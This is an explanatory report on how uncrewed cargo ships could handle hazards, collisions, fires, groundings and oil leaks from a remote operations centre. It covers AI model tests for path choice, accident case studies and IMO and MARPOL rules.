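In the test of scene understanding, each model had to describe the hazard, why it mattered and what to do. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1 but took almost a minute, while another scored 0.83 in under six seconds. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers against descriptions written by people. OpenAI's own models scored highest, so the grading may have been biased towards answers that resembled the grader's own. But OpenAI's models also led when human judgements were the standard, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole result.

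Choosing a path was harder. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene. The best model, using three votes per scene, chose an option the raters accepted in 68 per cent of scenes, compared with 45 per cent for always holding position and 50 per cent for always taking the path farthest to starboard. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The raters did not accept the model's choice in about a third of scenes, which is a lot for a system meant to keep the ship safe.

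For the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the chosen path at a speed of one knot. After a minute, the vessel was on average only 3.5 metres farther from the fire, with results ranging from 19.5 metres farther to 0.9 metres closer. Keeping the original course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer on average.

The models did worst with hazards that were small in the picture. Nearly two thirds of their answers about diver flags ranked in the weakest quarter of all answers, compared with about 1 per cent of their answers about fires. They often mistook flags or distant swimmers for buoys. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

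Christensen and colleagues tested the system on the water five times with a diver flag. A person triggered the alert by hand, so these runs did not test whether the ship would have noticed the hazard. The model then took about 30 seconds to choose what to do, during which a ship at 10 knots would have travelled 154 metres. The team recommends models that answer in under ten seconds and reassess the situation repeatedly, whereas their prototype chose only once.

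The method also assumes that the vessel starts from rest. It would therefore suit the container ship only after another fallback response had almost stopped it, and choosing where to stop is a large part of the problem.

It would not have helped in a complete outage either, because the researchers reached the models over the internet. If a model does not respond in time, the system holds position by default, an option the raters had rejected in more than half of the scenes. Christensen and colleagues suggest testing smaller models that could run in the ROC or on the vessel, though only a model on the vessel would still be available if the vessel lost all contact with shore.

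## What can be done from shore after a collision, grounding or fire?

If a ferry runs into the container ship from Herøya but the data link survives, the operator in the ROC still has cameras, alarms and control of the machinery. On a crewed ship, people would also go below to check how much water was coming in. In *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels*, Wróbel, Krata and Montewka point out that without those people, a ship's survival depends on how well its designers foresaw the accident, and possibly on the systems operators can control from shore.

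The table sorts the main tasks of the first hour by what each one needs.

| Emergency | Remote controls | Extra equipment built in beforehand | People on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Stop the engine, close watertight doors and valves, start pumps, send a distress call | Measure the water in each compartment, work out whether the ship will stay afloat | Plug a leak, prop up a bulging bulkhead, free a jammed door |
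| Grounding | Stop the engine, shift ballast water, drop the anchor | Measure the depth all round the hull, detect a slow leak into a tank | Inspect the hull, take soundings from a boat, rig a tow by hand |
| Fire | Stop fans and fuel pumps, close vents, release extinguishing gas | Confirm and locate the fire, cool the steel around it | Find a hidden fire, open a container, put out what the gas has left burning |

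Even the tasks in the first column require motorised doors and valves, and on many ships someone has to operate these by turning a wheel by hand.

An emergency can also take up all of an operator's attention. Øie and colleagues suggested that a critical event on one of their three hypothetical ships should automatically put the other two into a safe state. This would give the operators time to deal with the ship in trouble, but the other two could endanger traffic if they stopped in a fairway.

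### Flooding after a collision

The crew of a damaged ship sound the general alarm, count everyone and close the watertight doors. They lower a weighted tape down a pipe into each tank to check whether the level has changed. The engineers start the pumps while the master works out whether the ship will stay upright. If the hole is small, the crew may hammer in wooden plugs or wedge a patch against it with timber.

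The measurements are harder to replace than the pumps and doors. In chapter 19 of the MASS Code, IMO therefore calls for a stability control system that continuously checks whether the loaded ship is stable. After damage, it should show which compartments are flooding, how deep the ship lies in the water and how far it leans. It should keep working if any one component fails, and a person or an independent system should be able to monitor it for errors.

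This system should suggest remedies when an undamaged ship becomes unstable. For a damaged ship, IMO asks only that the system help people assess whether the ship will survive. The operator may therefore have to decide whether to pump out water, let more in on the other side to reduce the list, or leave the ship alone. A ROC can probably reach a naval architect by phone faster than a crew at sea can, but the architect would depend on the same sensors as the operator.

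Pumps can control flooding only if they remove water as fast as it enters. The inflow through a hole is roughly 0.6 × A × √(2gh), where A is the hole's area, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the hole's depth below the waterline. Three metres down, a hole 7 centimetres square lets in about 80 cubic metres an hour, and one 32 centimetres square lets in about 1,700. If the ship's pumps can remove 150 cubic metres an hour, an invented but plausible figure, an operator can keep up with the small leak but not the large one.

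Neither pumps nor people with timber would do much against the large hole, and the ship survives only if its bulkheads confine the water. A crew makes the most difference between these extremes, for example by plugging a leak enough for the pumps to keep up or by clearing a blocked pump.

Accident reports give some idea of how often having a crew on board affects the outcome. In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) reviewed 100 reports and judged how each accident would have turned out without a crew. They expected worse damage in six of the nine floodings, because crews had rearranged pipework or found a problem that every sensor had missed. In two others, crew members had made matters worse, for example because they were under stress.

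### Aground

There is often more time to respond to a grounding, although a falling tide can leave the ship resting on a few rocks. Before trying to back off, the crew stop the engine, check the tanks for leaks and measure the depth around the ship, because a ship with a hole in it may sink in deeper water.

After a grounding, an operator in the ROC can stop the engine, look up the tide and shift ballast water to lighten one end of the ship. Dropping the anchor may keep the wind from pushing the ship farther aground. But an ordinary echo sounder measures the depth only directly beneath it, so the operator needs more sensors or a crewed boat to find out which side the deep water is on.

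In 14 of the 33 groundings that Wróbel and colleagues examined, the ship could still refloat itself. They considered this possible by remote control if the operator could check the water depth around the hull, the hull's condition and the tank levels. Another 18 ships needed outside help, in large operations that involved the ship's own crew. On an uncrewed ship, a salvage company can send people to do the crew's work, but they must first reach the ship and learn their way around it.

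### Finding and fighting a fire

On a crewed ship, someone usually goes to look when a smoke detector goes off. If there is a fire, the crew shut off fuel and ventilation, spray water on the surrounding steel to stop the heat from spreading, and try to put the fire out with hoses or extinguishers. If this fails in an engine room, they seal the room and flood it with carbon dioxide.

Chapter 20 of the Code covers most of these steps. The ship should be able to detect, confirm and locate a fire, and the means of confirming it should be independent of the means of detecting it. For example, a heat camera could confirm a smoke detector's alarm. Operators in the ROC should be able to activate each active fire protection measure separately, see its status, and follow the smoke and the temperature in neighbouring spaces. They should also monitor the ship's stability during firefighting, since water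 from the hoses can make a ship top-heavy.

A remote operator fighting a fire on an empty ship has one clear advantage in not having to account for a crew before releasing carbon dioxide. The gas smothers a fire by displacing oxygen and can kill anyone in the space where it is released. In five of the 24 fires in the 100 reports, crew members had died or were missing at critical moments, which delayed its release. The remote operator still has to be sure that no technician or other visitor is aboard.

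Crew on board don't always learn much either. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an engine-room fire in which a chief mate and a seafarer prepared to go in at 23:34. The door was hot, and heat and thick smoke drove them out after about 30 seconds. A second attempt also failed, and the mate never saw any flames. At 23:40 the master decided to release the gas. An operator could have learned as much from temperature sensors in the room, without anyone being put in danger.

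Burning cargo is much harder to deal with from shore. In July 2010 the crew of the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* saw smoke coming from its forward part three hours after leaving Port Klang in Malaysia. They rigged hoses, cooled the most vital spots and released carbon dioxide into the holds below the fire, with help from other ships and an aircraft. It took at least 24 hours to get the fire under control. For days afterwards, people had to open containers to put out small fires inside them.

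Wróbel and colleagues judged that putting out this fire remotely would have been nearly impossible. A system able to do it would have to cover the entire ship and reach inside closed containers. Keeping dangerous goods off uncrewed ships would help, but shippers sometimes fail to declare them.

A crew cannot always put out a fire, however. When one broke out in a hold of the container ship *Maersk Honam* in March 2018, about 900 nautical miles west of India, all 27 people aboard responded. They cooled the surrounding steel and released carbon dioxide but could not put the fire out, according to the Government of Singapore's investigation report (2020). Wróbel and colleagues thought that three of the 24 fires they studied would have consumed the ship with or without a crew. In 16 of the fires, they expected more damage to the ship and cargo if there had been no crew.

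### The fire on *Finnmaster*

The cargo ship *Finnmaster* left Hull on the evening of 19 September 2021 with a crew of 16. The table lists the times of the main events, taken from The Maritime Executive's *MAIB Cites Mechanical Failures, Modifications and Crew Response to Fire*, alongside what an operator ashore would have needed.

| Time after leaving the dock | What happened | What a remote operator would have needed |
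|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | Smoke alarms sounded for a fire in the auxiliary engine room | A detector and a heat camera |
| 11 minutes | The first tug came alongside | A towline that a tug can pick up without help |
| By 12 minutes | The ship had lost all main electrical power and propulsion | Backup power for the data link, cameras and fire systems |
| 22 minutes | The second tug came alongside | Someone to coordinate both tugs by radio |
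| About 50 minutes | The ship was back at a dock | A way to moor without a deck crew |

An operator could have detected this fire and ordered the release of carbon dioxide, but only half the gas cylinders opened. *Safety warning issued after discovery of blocked fixed CO2 fire extinguishing system* (2022), from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), traces the fault to a hose coupling that the manufacturer had not bored through completely. The crew then had to go back into the room and finish putting out the fire with dry powder extinguishers.

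With nobody aboard, the operator would have needed a second extinguishing system that didn't depend on the first. IMO wants control stations to show faults in fire protection systems. A pressure sensor on each cylinder might have shown that half had stayed shut, but without a second system the operator would have had no way to fix the problem. Testing only the electronics before the fire would probably not have revealed the blocked coupling.

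Nautilus Federation's *MAIB calls for global fire safety overhaul after Finnmaster cargo vessel blaze* reports that the backup power also failed because the emergency generator's circuit breaker malfunctioned, leaving critical systems without power. A powder extinguisher works without electricity, but an operator ashore could have lost the pumps, the cameras and, unless it had its own battery, the data link.

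Under chapter 20, a ship should remain under control or enter a fallback state after a fire in a single compartment directly linked to its control. On *Finnmaster*, a fire in one compartment left the ship drifting within four minutes. A ship of this design therefore probably could not operate without a crew under the Code unless its flag state accepted drifting as a fallback state.

The crew of *Finnmaster* had trouble with their equipment, but the ship was still inside the harbour, and a tug arrived three minutes after the alarm.

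### A tow with nobody on deck

Tugs are rarely so close in open water. On 28 April 2021 an engine-room fire broke out on the container ship *President Eisenhower* about 17 miles southwest of Santa Barbara, California. *NTSB Says Incorrectly Installed Fuel Tubing Caused Engine Room Fire* reports that a crew member on watch noticed smoke coming from an open hatch. The crew used hoses and a water mist system before carbon dioxide put the fire out, according to NTSB's *Engine Room Fire aboard Containership President Eisenhower*. The ship lost propulsion and drifted for several hours before it was towed to Los Angeles. gCaptain's *U.S.-Flag Containership Not Under Command After Fire in Santa Barbara Channel* gives its speed towards the coast as about one knot.

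If an uncrewed ship loses propulsion six nautical miles offshore and drifts towards the coast at two knots, it will reach the shore in three hours, or run aground sooner if the water becomes too shallow. If the nearest suitable tug is 40 nautical miles away and makes 12 knots, it will need three hours and 20 minutes and arrive too late.

The tug crew also need time to attach a line. Normally they throw a light line to people on the ship, who use it to haul the heavy towline aboard and secure it. A ship with nobody on deck needs a towline that is already attached and drops into the water with a float for the tug to pick up.

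SOLAS has long required emergency towing equipment on large tankers. IMO's 1994 guidelines say a tanker's crew should be able to deploy the gear at the stern within 15 minutes in harbour conditions. Under chapter 23 of the MASS Code, the SOLAS requirements should apply to every MASS, and an operator or the ship's software should be able to deploy the gear if there is no other quick way to do so.

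The next table assumes that attaching the line takes 15 minutes after the tug arrives.

| Situation | Ship reaches the shore after | Line is fast after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tug leaves at once | 3 h | 3 h 35 min | 35 min too late |
| The operator waits 30 minutes before calling the tug | 3 h | 4 h 5 min | 65 min too late |
| The anchor drags but halves the drift speed over the last two miles | 4 h | 3 h 35 min | 25 min to spare |
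| The ship drifts at one knot throughout | 6 h | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 25 min to spare |

An operator should therefore call the tug before finding out why the engine stopped, even if this sometimes means paying for a tug that proves unnecessary. Being able to drop the anchor from shore can matter as much as the towline. Engineers on board could also use the three hours to try to restart the engine. This may be the most valuable thing a crew does in this situation, though *President Eisenhower*, with 22 people aboard, still needed a tow.

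A company can do the same calculation when it plans a route. At these speeds, the tug would have to start within 33 miles to secure a towline in time. If no tug is that close, the ship could sail farther offshore or carry a second means of propulsion.

Small vessels are easier to recover. Under Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice*, support staff should be able to recover a "dead ship" (one without power) and carry out the initial response to fire, flooding or grounding locally. That is realistic for a survey boat with a launch nearby, but much less so for a loaded container ship in a gale, where even getting someone aboard from a helicopter or small boat may be dangerous.

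### When other people need rescuing

After a collision, the people in danger may be on the other ship. International law obliges a master to assist them if the master can do so without serious danger to their own ship, crew and passengers. Eight of the 19 collisions in the 100 reports involved serious or complicated damage that required help from shore, or an evacuation in which another ship picked up the survivors. In one case, one ship's crew had to abandon it, and Wróbel and colleagues doubted that an uncrewed ship could have done much to pick them up.

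IMO member states discussed whether ships without a crew should have to help in search and rescue. MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports that IMO decided in June 2025 that these ships should help and need a plan for doing so. Under chapter 21 of the Code, each ship should have its own plan and procedures, and its rescue equipment should be safe to use with or without a crew aboard.

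The operator could bring the ship close to people in the water, shelter them from the waves with its hull, light the area and pass information to the coastguard. With suitable equipment, the operator could also release a life raft or lower a ladder. But someone who has been in cold water for half an hour may be unable to climb a ladder or even hold on to a rope. A crew can send a boat or haul the person up, whereas a remote operator would need a device that can lift someone who cannot assist in their own rescue, and enough control at very low speed to avoid running them over.

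IMO's requirement therefore guarantees much less help than a crew could give. This shortfall matters most far from land, where the uncrewed ship may be the only one close enough to help.

### Accidents with uncrewed boats

Uncrewed vessels have so far been small, so their accidents provide little evidence about flooding or cargo fires. In the best-known recent case, two drone boats collided during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the other hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the first boat adrift and the second approaching at high speed.

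The people running the test knew the first boat had stalled and could work on its software, but they didn't get it moving in time, and nobody stopped the second boat before it hit the first. The first boat had in effect stopped in the path of other traffic, which is one of the dangers of using a stop as a fallback state.

A few weeks earlier, an accident with another autonomous boat in a separate Navy test had thrown the captain of a support boat into the water. GMT8 Press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025) attributes both accidents to software faults and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation is tentative because the article's description of the collision differs from Reuters' in several details. If it is right, an override that ran through the same software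 could also have failed, which would support IMO's provision that the override should be independent of the system it overrides.

The captain's fall also shows that an uncrewed boat can endanger the people who work around it. People get close to these boats when they tow, launch or repair them, and the boats may move without warning.

### Fewer accidents, worse damage?

With so few accidents to study, researchers have to estimate how conventional accidents would have gone without a crew. Wróbel and colleagues first classified the causes of each accident and judged whether it would have been more or less likely on an uncrewed ship. They then assumed that it had happened anyway and asked whether a crew would have made the outcome better or worse. The table gives their results for the first step.

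| Accident | Cases | Less likely without a crew | More likely | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

Groundings and collisions account for 40 of the 47 accidents that became less likely. Of the other 48 accidents in the sample, 12 became more likely and seven became less likely. Poor maintenance caused the seven fires that became more likely, and maintenance is one of the hardest jobs to do from shore.

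The improvement in navigation depends on a generous assumption by Wróbel and colleagues that the ship's systems would handle most normal conditions and detect unexpected situations in ample time. They attributed many of the groundings to distracted officers or bad passage plans, which software may well prevent. But many of the collisions happened because nobody kept a proper lookout, and software that fails to detect a boat will make the same mistake.

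The second step was somewhat biased against uncrewed ships. Wróbel and colleagues rated an outcome as worse without a crew if people had inspected an enclosed space or reconfigured equipment by hand. They rated it as better only if there were deaths or serious injuries, or if the crew's presence had limited what could be done. They acknowledge this bias, and rated only about 30 per cent of their results as having low uncertainty.

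Accident reports also have the opposite bias, because they leave out the accidents that crews prevented, a point the German shipping magazine Hansa (2021) makes about near misses. *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, 2021) adds that usually nobody reports an equipment failure that the crew fix, but if they fail to fix it, the report may give human error as the cause. The common claim that people cause 60 to 90 per cent of accidents therefore doesn't mean that removing them would prevent that many.

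Uncrewed ships may therefore have fewer collisions and groundings but suffer more damage from some accidents. The evidence for greater damage is strongest for fires and floodings. In 11 of the 19 collisions, the ships had little damage and could continue their voyages, so a crew would have made no difference to the outcome.

Automation could prevent collisions and groundings, but greater damage from other accidents could cancel that benefit. De Vos and colleagues' database records the loss of 1,724 cargo, fishing and service ships between 2000 and 2018. Collisions, groundings and contact with fixed objects caused 513 of these losses, and other accidents caused 1,211. If automation prevented all 513, a 42 per cent rise in the other losses would cancel the gain. If it prevented half of them, a 21 per cent rise would be enough.

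### Fewer lives at risk

Supporters of uncrewed ships can reply that it is better to lose a ship than its crew. De Vos and colleagues counted 3,306 deaths in serious accidents over the 19 years, or about 174 a year. If all cargo ships shorter than 120 metres had sailed without a crew and had just as many accidents, deaths would have fallen by 47.4 per cent, or about 83 a year. If all cargo ships had sailed without a crew, deaths would have fallen by 69.5 per cent, or 121 a year.

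If cargo ships had kept their crews but avoided every collision, grounding and contact, deaths would have fallen by only 15.7 per cent. The argument that autonomous ships would save lives therefore rests mainly on having nobody aboard, and much less on better navigation. It is strongest for small cargo ships, which made up 23 per cent of the fleet in the study but accounted for nearly half of the deaths.

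These estimates leave out workplace accidents such as falls overboard, so the benefit could be larger. Such accidents caused 308 of the 696 deaths that the European Maritime Safety Agency recorded from 2011 to 2018. The benefit could also be smaller, because de Vos and colleagues assumed that fires, machinery failures and sinkings would not become more frequent. They reasoned that regulators would not let less safe ships into service in large numbers. Their estimates also do not count any extra deaths among salvage crews, or among people on other ships whom a crew could have rescued.

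A ship with two or three people left on board gets little of this benefit. The crew are still exposed to fire and flooding but may be too few to send a team into a smoke-filled engine room while someone else runs the pumps and talks to the coastguard. The gradual crew cuts on the Norwegian ships could therefore make emergencies harder for those who remain, unless the equipment improves first or the crew's main task becomes leaving the ship safely.

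Responders also face danger. gCaptain's *Fire on the Grande Costa D'Avorio ship* reports that two firefighters from shore died after becoming trapped between cars below deck during a cargo ship fire. The NTSB criticised the fire department for entering the garage decks after carbon dioxide had been released, because opening the space let oxygen back in.

An uncrewed ship has nobody on board to warn firefighters about this, so the ROC has to warn them. IMO calls for procedures to send responders the relevant data and for a way to talk to them throughout the fire. Responders should also be able to isolate the extinguishing system, and check that it is isolated, before they go in. Other safeguards should prevent anyone ashore from starting machinery while people are working on it.

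The ROC can also tell responders that there is nobody to search for, which removes the most urgent reason to enter a burning ship. They can then cool the hull from outside and wait for the fire to run out of oxygen, unless the heat threatens a fuel tank.

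## What can be done from shore when a ship is polluting the sea?

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage scrapes a rock at night and carries on with a hole about 7 centimetres square in the side of a fuel tank, three metres below the waterline. In this invented example, the ship holds 400 cubic metres of fuel oil, 240 of them in that tank. A single steel plate separated the fuel from the sea, because MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, requires a protective space around fuel tanks only on newer ships that can carry at least 600 cubic metres of fuel.

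The table follows the response from the first sign of oil.

| Step | What a crew does by hand | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the leak | Reads the gauges, smells oil, sees a sheen from the rail | Level and pressure sensors, cameras that work at night |
| Confirm it | Lowers a tape with a paste that changes colour in water | A water detector at the bottom of the tank, software that compares tank levels with fuel burned |
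| Stop the flow | Closes valves, clamps a pipe, plugs a crack | Motorised valves, but nothing that plugs cracks reliably |
| Move the fuel | Opens valves in the right order, rigs a portable pump | Motorised valves, fixed pumps and heaters with backup power |
| Report | Calls the coastguard | A call from the ROC |
| Contain the oil | Blocks the deck drains, spreads absorbent material | Drains that close remotely, boats from shore |

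### Slowing a leak from the ROC

In the first minute the ship loses about one cubic metre of fuel. If the tank has a floor area of 40 square metres, the level falls by 2.6 centimetres. A sensor accurate to one centimetre can detect this drop in calm water. In waves the fuel sloshes, and the software may have to average its readings over several minutes before it raises an alarm.

The operator then has to rule out innocent explanations. The engine burns fuel all the time, and an open valve may have let some fuel run into another tank. Software can check both by adding up the contents of all the tanks and allowing for what the engine has used. If fuel is still missing, it has probably left the ship. A camera may not confirm this, because dark oil is hard to see on the water at night and the ship is moving away from the slick.

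If a pipe has burst, closing a valve at the tank stops the leak. SOLAS already requires many fuel tanks to have a valve that someone can close from outside the room, and a motor can close it as well as a person can. But closing a valve can't stop a leak from a hole in the tank itself. Fuel flows out until the pressure of the fuel above the hole equals the pressure of the sea outside. With fuel at 950 kilograms per cubic metre and seawater at 1,025, three metres of seawater above the hole balance 3 × 1,025 ÷ 950, or 3.24 metres of fuel. The fuel in this tank stands five metres above the hole, so the top 1.76 metres, or 71 cubic metres, will run out in a little over two hours.

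The operator can shorten the leak by pumping fuel from the damaged tank into an undamaged one. The next table assumes a pump that moves 25 cubic metres an hour and uses the same flow formula as for flooding.

| When pumping starts | Oil lost before the pressures balance |
|---|---|
| At once | 43 m³ |
| After 30 minutes | 51 m³ |
| After an hour | 59 m³ |
| Never | 71 m³ |

In the first hour of delay, 16 cubic metres of fuel leak out, so a quick decision in the ROC matters more than a perfect diagnosis. The calculation stops when the pressures balance, but some fuel still leaks after that. Seawater is heavier than fuel, so it enters through the lower part of the hole and displaces the fuel below the hole, up to another 40 cubic metres if the hole is a metre above the tank floor. Pumping should therefore continue after the pressures balance.

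The transfer depends on another tank having room and on the valves being motor-driven. Heavy fuel oil must also be kept warm or it becomes too thick to pump, so a power cut that stops the heaters can end the transfer even if the pump has its own supply. IMO's MASS Code calls for essential systems to stay powered in an emergency, but does not specify whether fuel pumps and heaters count as essential.

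Moving fuel also changes how the ship floats. Heeling the ship towards the damaged side can keep oil in, because it puts the hole deeper and raises the pressure outside. Putting the hole half a metre deeper would hold back about 22 cubic metres of oil. Heeling would also reduce the ship's margin against capsizing, so an operator should not try it without a stability calculation.

Once oil is in the water, a crew on board can do little more than an operator ashore. Most cargo ships carry absorbent material for spills on deck, but no floating barriers or boats to tow them. A slick drifts with the current and at roughly 3 per cent of the wind speed, so a wind of 10 metres per second moves it about a kilometre an hour. If the nearest response vessel is three hours away, the wind alone will have moved the oil about three kilometres by the time it arrives. Floating barriers also begin to lose oil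 when water moves across them at more than about 0.7 knots. The operator can help most by calling responders early and giving them the ship's position, the fuel type and the estimated quantity spilled. Tank sensors may provide a more accurate estimate than anyone on deck could.

### Leaks that sensors miss

A slow leak is harder to detect from the tank level. If a cracked weld lets out five litres an hour, the level in the same tank takes 80 hours to fall by one centimetre. Cooling the fuel by two or three degrees lowers the level by about as much, so no alarm would distinguish the leak from ordinary variation. Yet 120 litres a day is enough to be visible on the water. On the scale that North Sea countries use to estimate spills from the air, a silvery sheen can contain as little as 40 litres per square kilometre.

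Leaks are easier to detect in small tanks. Many ships have a seal around the propeller shaft that draws lubricating oil from a small tank above it. If that tank has a surface of 0.2 square metres, a leak of 5 litres an hour lowers the level by 2.5 centimetres an hour. Designers can therefore catch many small leaks by measuring levels in small tanks close to the equipment and by putting oil detectors in drip trays. Hydraulic hoses on deck and refuelling connections need something similar, because at present people usually find leaks there by noticing a puddle.

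MARPOL also covers bilge water, the oily water that collects at the bottom of the ship. Ships may discharge it only after treatment, when it contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million. Ships of 10,000 gross tonnage or more must have equipment that automatically stops the discharge above that limit, which suits an uncrewed ship well. Having no crew also removes one source of pollution, since some engineers have rigged illegal pipes to bypass the treatment. But a dirty or badly calibrated oil meter can show oily water as within the limit for weeks, and somebody has to come aboard to clean the meter.

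### Duties written for people on board

Although the Code is voluntary, autonomous ships must comply with MARPOL, which is mandatory. They must also comply with the other mandatory IMO instruments that apply to them, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026). A flag state cannot excuse a ship from MARPOL by giving it a certificate under the Code.

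MARPOL provides for ships with nobody aboard only if they are barges. Amendments in force since 2022 let flag states exempt these barges from surveys and certificates if they have no engine and carry no oil. An uncrewed cargo ship with fuel in its tanks does not qualify.

**The emergency plan.** Regulation 37 of MARPOL's Annex I requires a shipboard oil pollution emergency plan on oil tankers from 150 gross tonnage and other ships from 400. The plan must have at least four parts:

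- how the master or another person in charge reports a spill
- a list of people and authorities to contact
- what "persons on board" must do immediately to reduce or control the discharge
- the procedures and the point of contact "on the ship" for working with the authorities ashore

The first two work just as well from a ROC. The third has no one to carry it out, and the fourth requires a contact on a ship that has no crew aboard. A flag state could approve a plan that gives these tasks to remote operators and machinery. This would serve the regulation's purpose but would be harder to reconcile with its wording. Annex I lets flag states accept alternative equipment that is at least as effective, but not operating methods in place of the design features it prescribes.

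The same regulation provides some precedent for handling part of the response ashore. It requires tankers of 5,000 tonnes deadweight or more to have prompt access to shore-based computer programs that calculate damage stability and remaining strength. These programs support a crew but do not replace one.

The plan also has to be on board and in the working language of the master and officers. The Code extends SOLAS's rules on working language to the ROC, so an operator in Norway and a master in the Philippines would need a common language. The ROC also needs its own copy of the plan, because keeping the only copy on a ship with no one aboard would meet MARPOL's literal requirement but leave nobody able to use it.

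The duty to report under MARPOL's Protocol I is much easier to meet from shore. It falls on "the master or other person having charge" of the ship, and that person can be at a desk. The report must go to the nearest coastal state without delay, by the fastest channel available. The duty covers probable discharges as well as actual ones and, on ships of 15 metres or more, damage or breakdowns that affect safety. The operator in the example should therefore report when the ship hits the rock, without waiting to find out whether a tank is leaking.

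The protocol also covers ships that cannot report. If the crew have abandoned the ship, or its report is incomplete or unobtainable, the owner, charterer, manager or operator must take over the duty as far as possible. This sometimes happens with crewed ships. When the chemical tanker *Med Emre* capsized off Ibiza on 25 November 2026, Spanish authorities rescued all 17 crew, one of whom later died, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief tells shipping nations to deliver on global emissions deal* (2026). From then on, any information about its tanks had to come from shore or from people outside the ship. An uncrewed ship that loses its data link is in this position immediately, so the company should have a draft report ready stating where the ship was, what it carried and what it will do next.

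Under regulation 4 of Annex I, oil that escapes because of damage to the ship does not breach the discharge limits if people took "all reasonable precautions" to prevent or minimise the discharge after the damage occurred or the discharge was discovered. This exception does not apply if the owner or master intended the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result.

It is unclear what counts as reasonable without a crew. An owner could argue that the operator used every control the ship had. On that reading, a ship with few remote controls has an easier defence than a well-equipped one, because the regulation covers what people did after the damage, not what the designers left out. A prosecutor could reply that the right comparison is a conventional ship, whose crew would have started moving fuel within minutes. The second reading fits the Code better, since its approval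 process calls for the level of environmental protection expected of a conventional ship. No court seems to have had to choose between them yet. The time of discovery could also matter, if oil leaked for six hours before anyone knew because a sensor was weak.

The 1990 OPRC Convention, on preparing for and responding to oil pollution, mostly binds governments. They must keep a national contingency plan, a contact point that can receive reports at any hour, and a minimum of equipment, regardless of who, if anyone, is aboard the ship.

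Masters and others in charge of ships must report oil that they see at sea, whoever spilled it. An officer on the bridge might notice a slick by its colour or smell, but an autonomous navigation system is designed to detect objects that the ship could hit, not oil. Software could learn to recognise slicks on camera or on radar, where oil shows up as a smooth patch, but a designer who reads only the collision rules would have no reason to include this. Strictly, the duty covers an "observed event", so failing to notice oil breaks no rule. If many ships sailed without crews, however, coastal states would lose many of the people who can spot oil at sea.

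### What IMO has done about pollution

The Code mentions environmental protection in its preamble, its statement of purpose and its provisions on risk assessment and manning. Its chapters on specific functions cover navigation, connectivity, remote operations, stability, fire, search and rescue, cargo, anchoring and towing, and machinery, but none covers pollution response. The nearest provisions are general, such as those on contingency plans and on response data, which should be available wherever people are working on the emergency.

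The Code comes from IMO's safety committee and supplements other treaties only where they don't deal adequately with autonomous ships. Pollution treaties belong to another body, the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC). The Code therefore leaves MARPOL to MEPC, which has barely begun its work on autonomous ships.

Three IMO committees, those on safety, law and facilitation (which deals with port formalities), reviewed their treaties for obstacles to autonomous ships, according to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*. The Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC) was not among them. In 2024 the safety committee agreed to invite MEPC to consider autonomous ships in its own instruments, according to an IMO presentation on the work. MEPC responded by asking for proposals. It "reiterated its invitation" to governments and organisations to submit concrete ones, according to IMO's contribution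 to a United Nations review of ocean affairs.

That changed at MEPC's 84th session, which ended on 1 May 2026. The committee agreed to work out how the treaties and codes it is responsible for should deal with autonomous ships, and gave the task to its sub-committee on pollution prevention and response.

It is less certain when the work will start, because two IMO documents differ. *MEPC 84th session* (2026), a summary for the public, lists it among tasks for "the next two years". *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026) places it on the post-biennial agenda, which lists accepted work not yet included in the current two-year programme, running to the end of 2027. The report is the formal record, so it is probably more reliable. If it is right, work on MARPOL may begin in 2028, the same year as the drafting of the mandatory Code, with no experience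 of spills to draw on.

MEPC's next session opened on 30 November 2026. The secretary-general's opening remarks, as Cyprus Mail reported them, covered greenhouse gases, ballast water, plastic litter and underwater noise, but not autonomous ships. The omission is only a weak sign of the committee's priorities, because a speech does not cover a whole agenda.

The committee keeps changing the rules that autonomous ships will have to meet. In the spring it approved draft amendments to Annex I on tanks for oily bilge water and on the form of the Oil Record Book, in which officers log and sign for what happens to oily waste. Someone will have to review each such change to see how it applies to a ship with no crew aboard.

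Until MEPC acts, the best tool is the Code's regulatory gap analysis, in which the company must list where its ship deviates from existing rules and justify the alternative. The flag state then records the deviations it has authorised. A careful company would include regulation 37 in that list. But the analysis binds only the flag state that accepts it, and an inspector in a foreign port could still ask who on board carries out the emergency plan.

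### When the coastal state steps in

Within 12 nautical miles of its coast, a state has sovereignty and wide powers to direct a leaking ship. Farther out, it has to rely on the Intervention Convention of 1969 and article 221 of UNCLOS. Under the 1969 convention, a state may take measures on the high seas against a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution to its coast or related interests. The danger must follow from a maritime casualty that can reasonably be expected to have major harmful consequences. A spill of 70 cubic metres drifting out to sea would be unlikely to qualify, but a ship drifting towards a bird reserve with 400 cubic metres of oil aboard might.

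The state must first consult the flag state and notify anyone whose interests it knows its measures will affect, unless the matter is extremely urgent. Its measures must be proportionate to the damage, and it must do its best to avoid risk to human life. If nobody is aboard, the state could more easily justify towing the ship out in a storm, burning its fuel or sinking it. Owners and insurers may not have considered this consequence of removing the crew.

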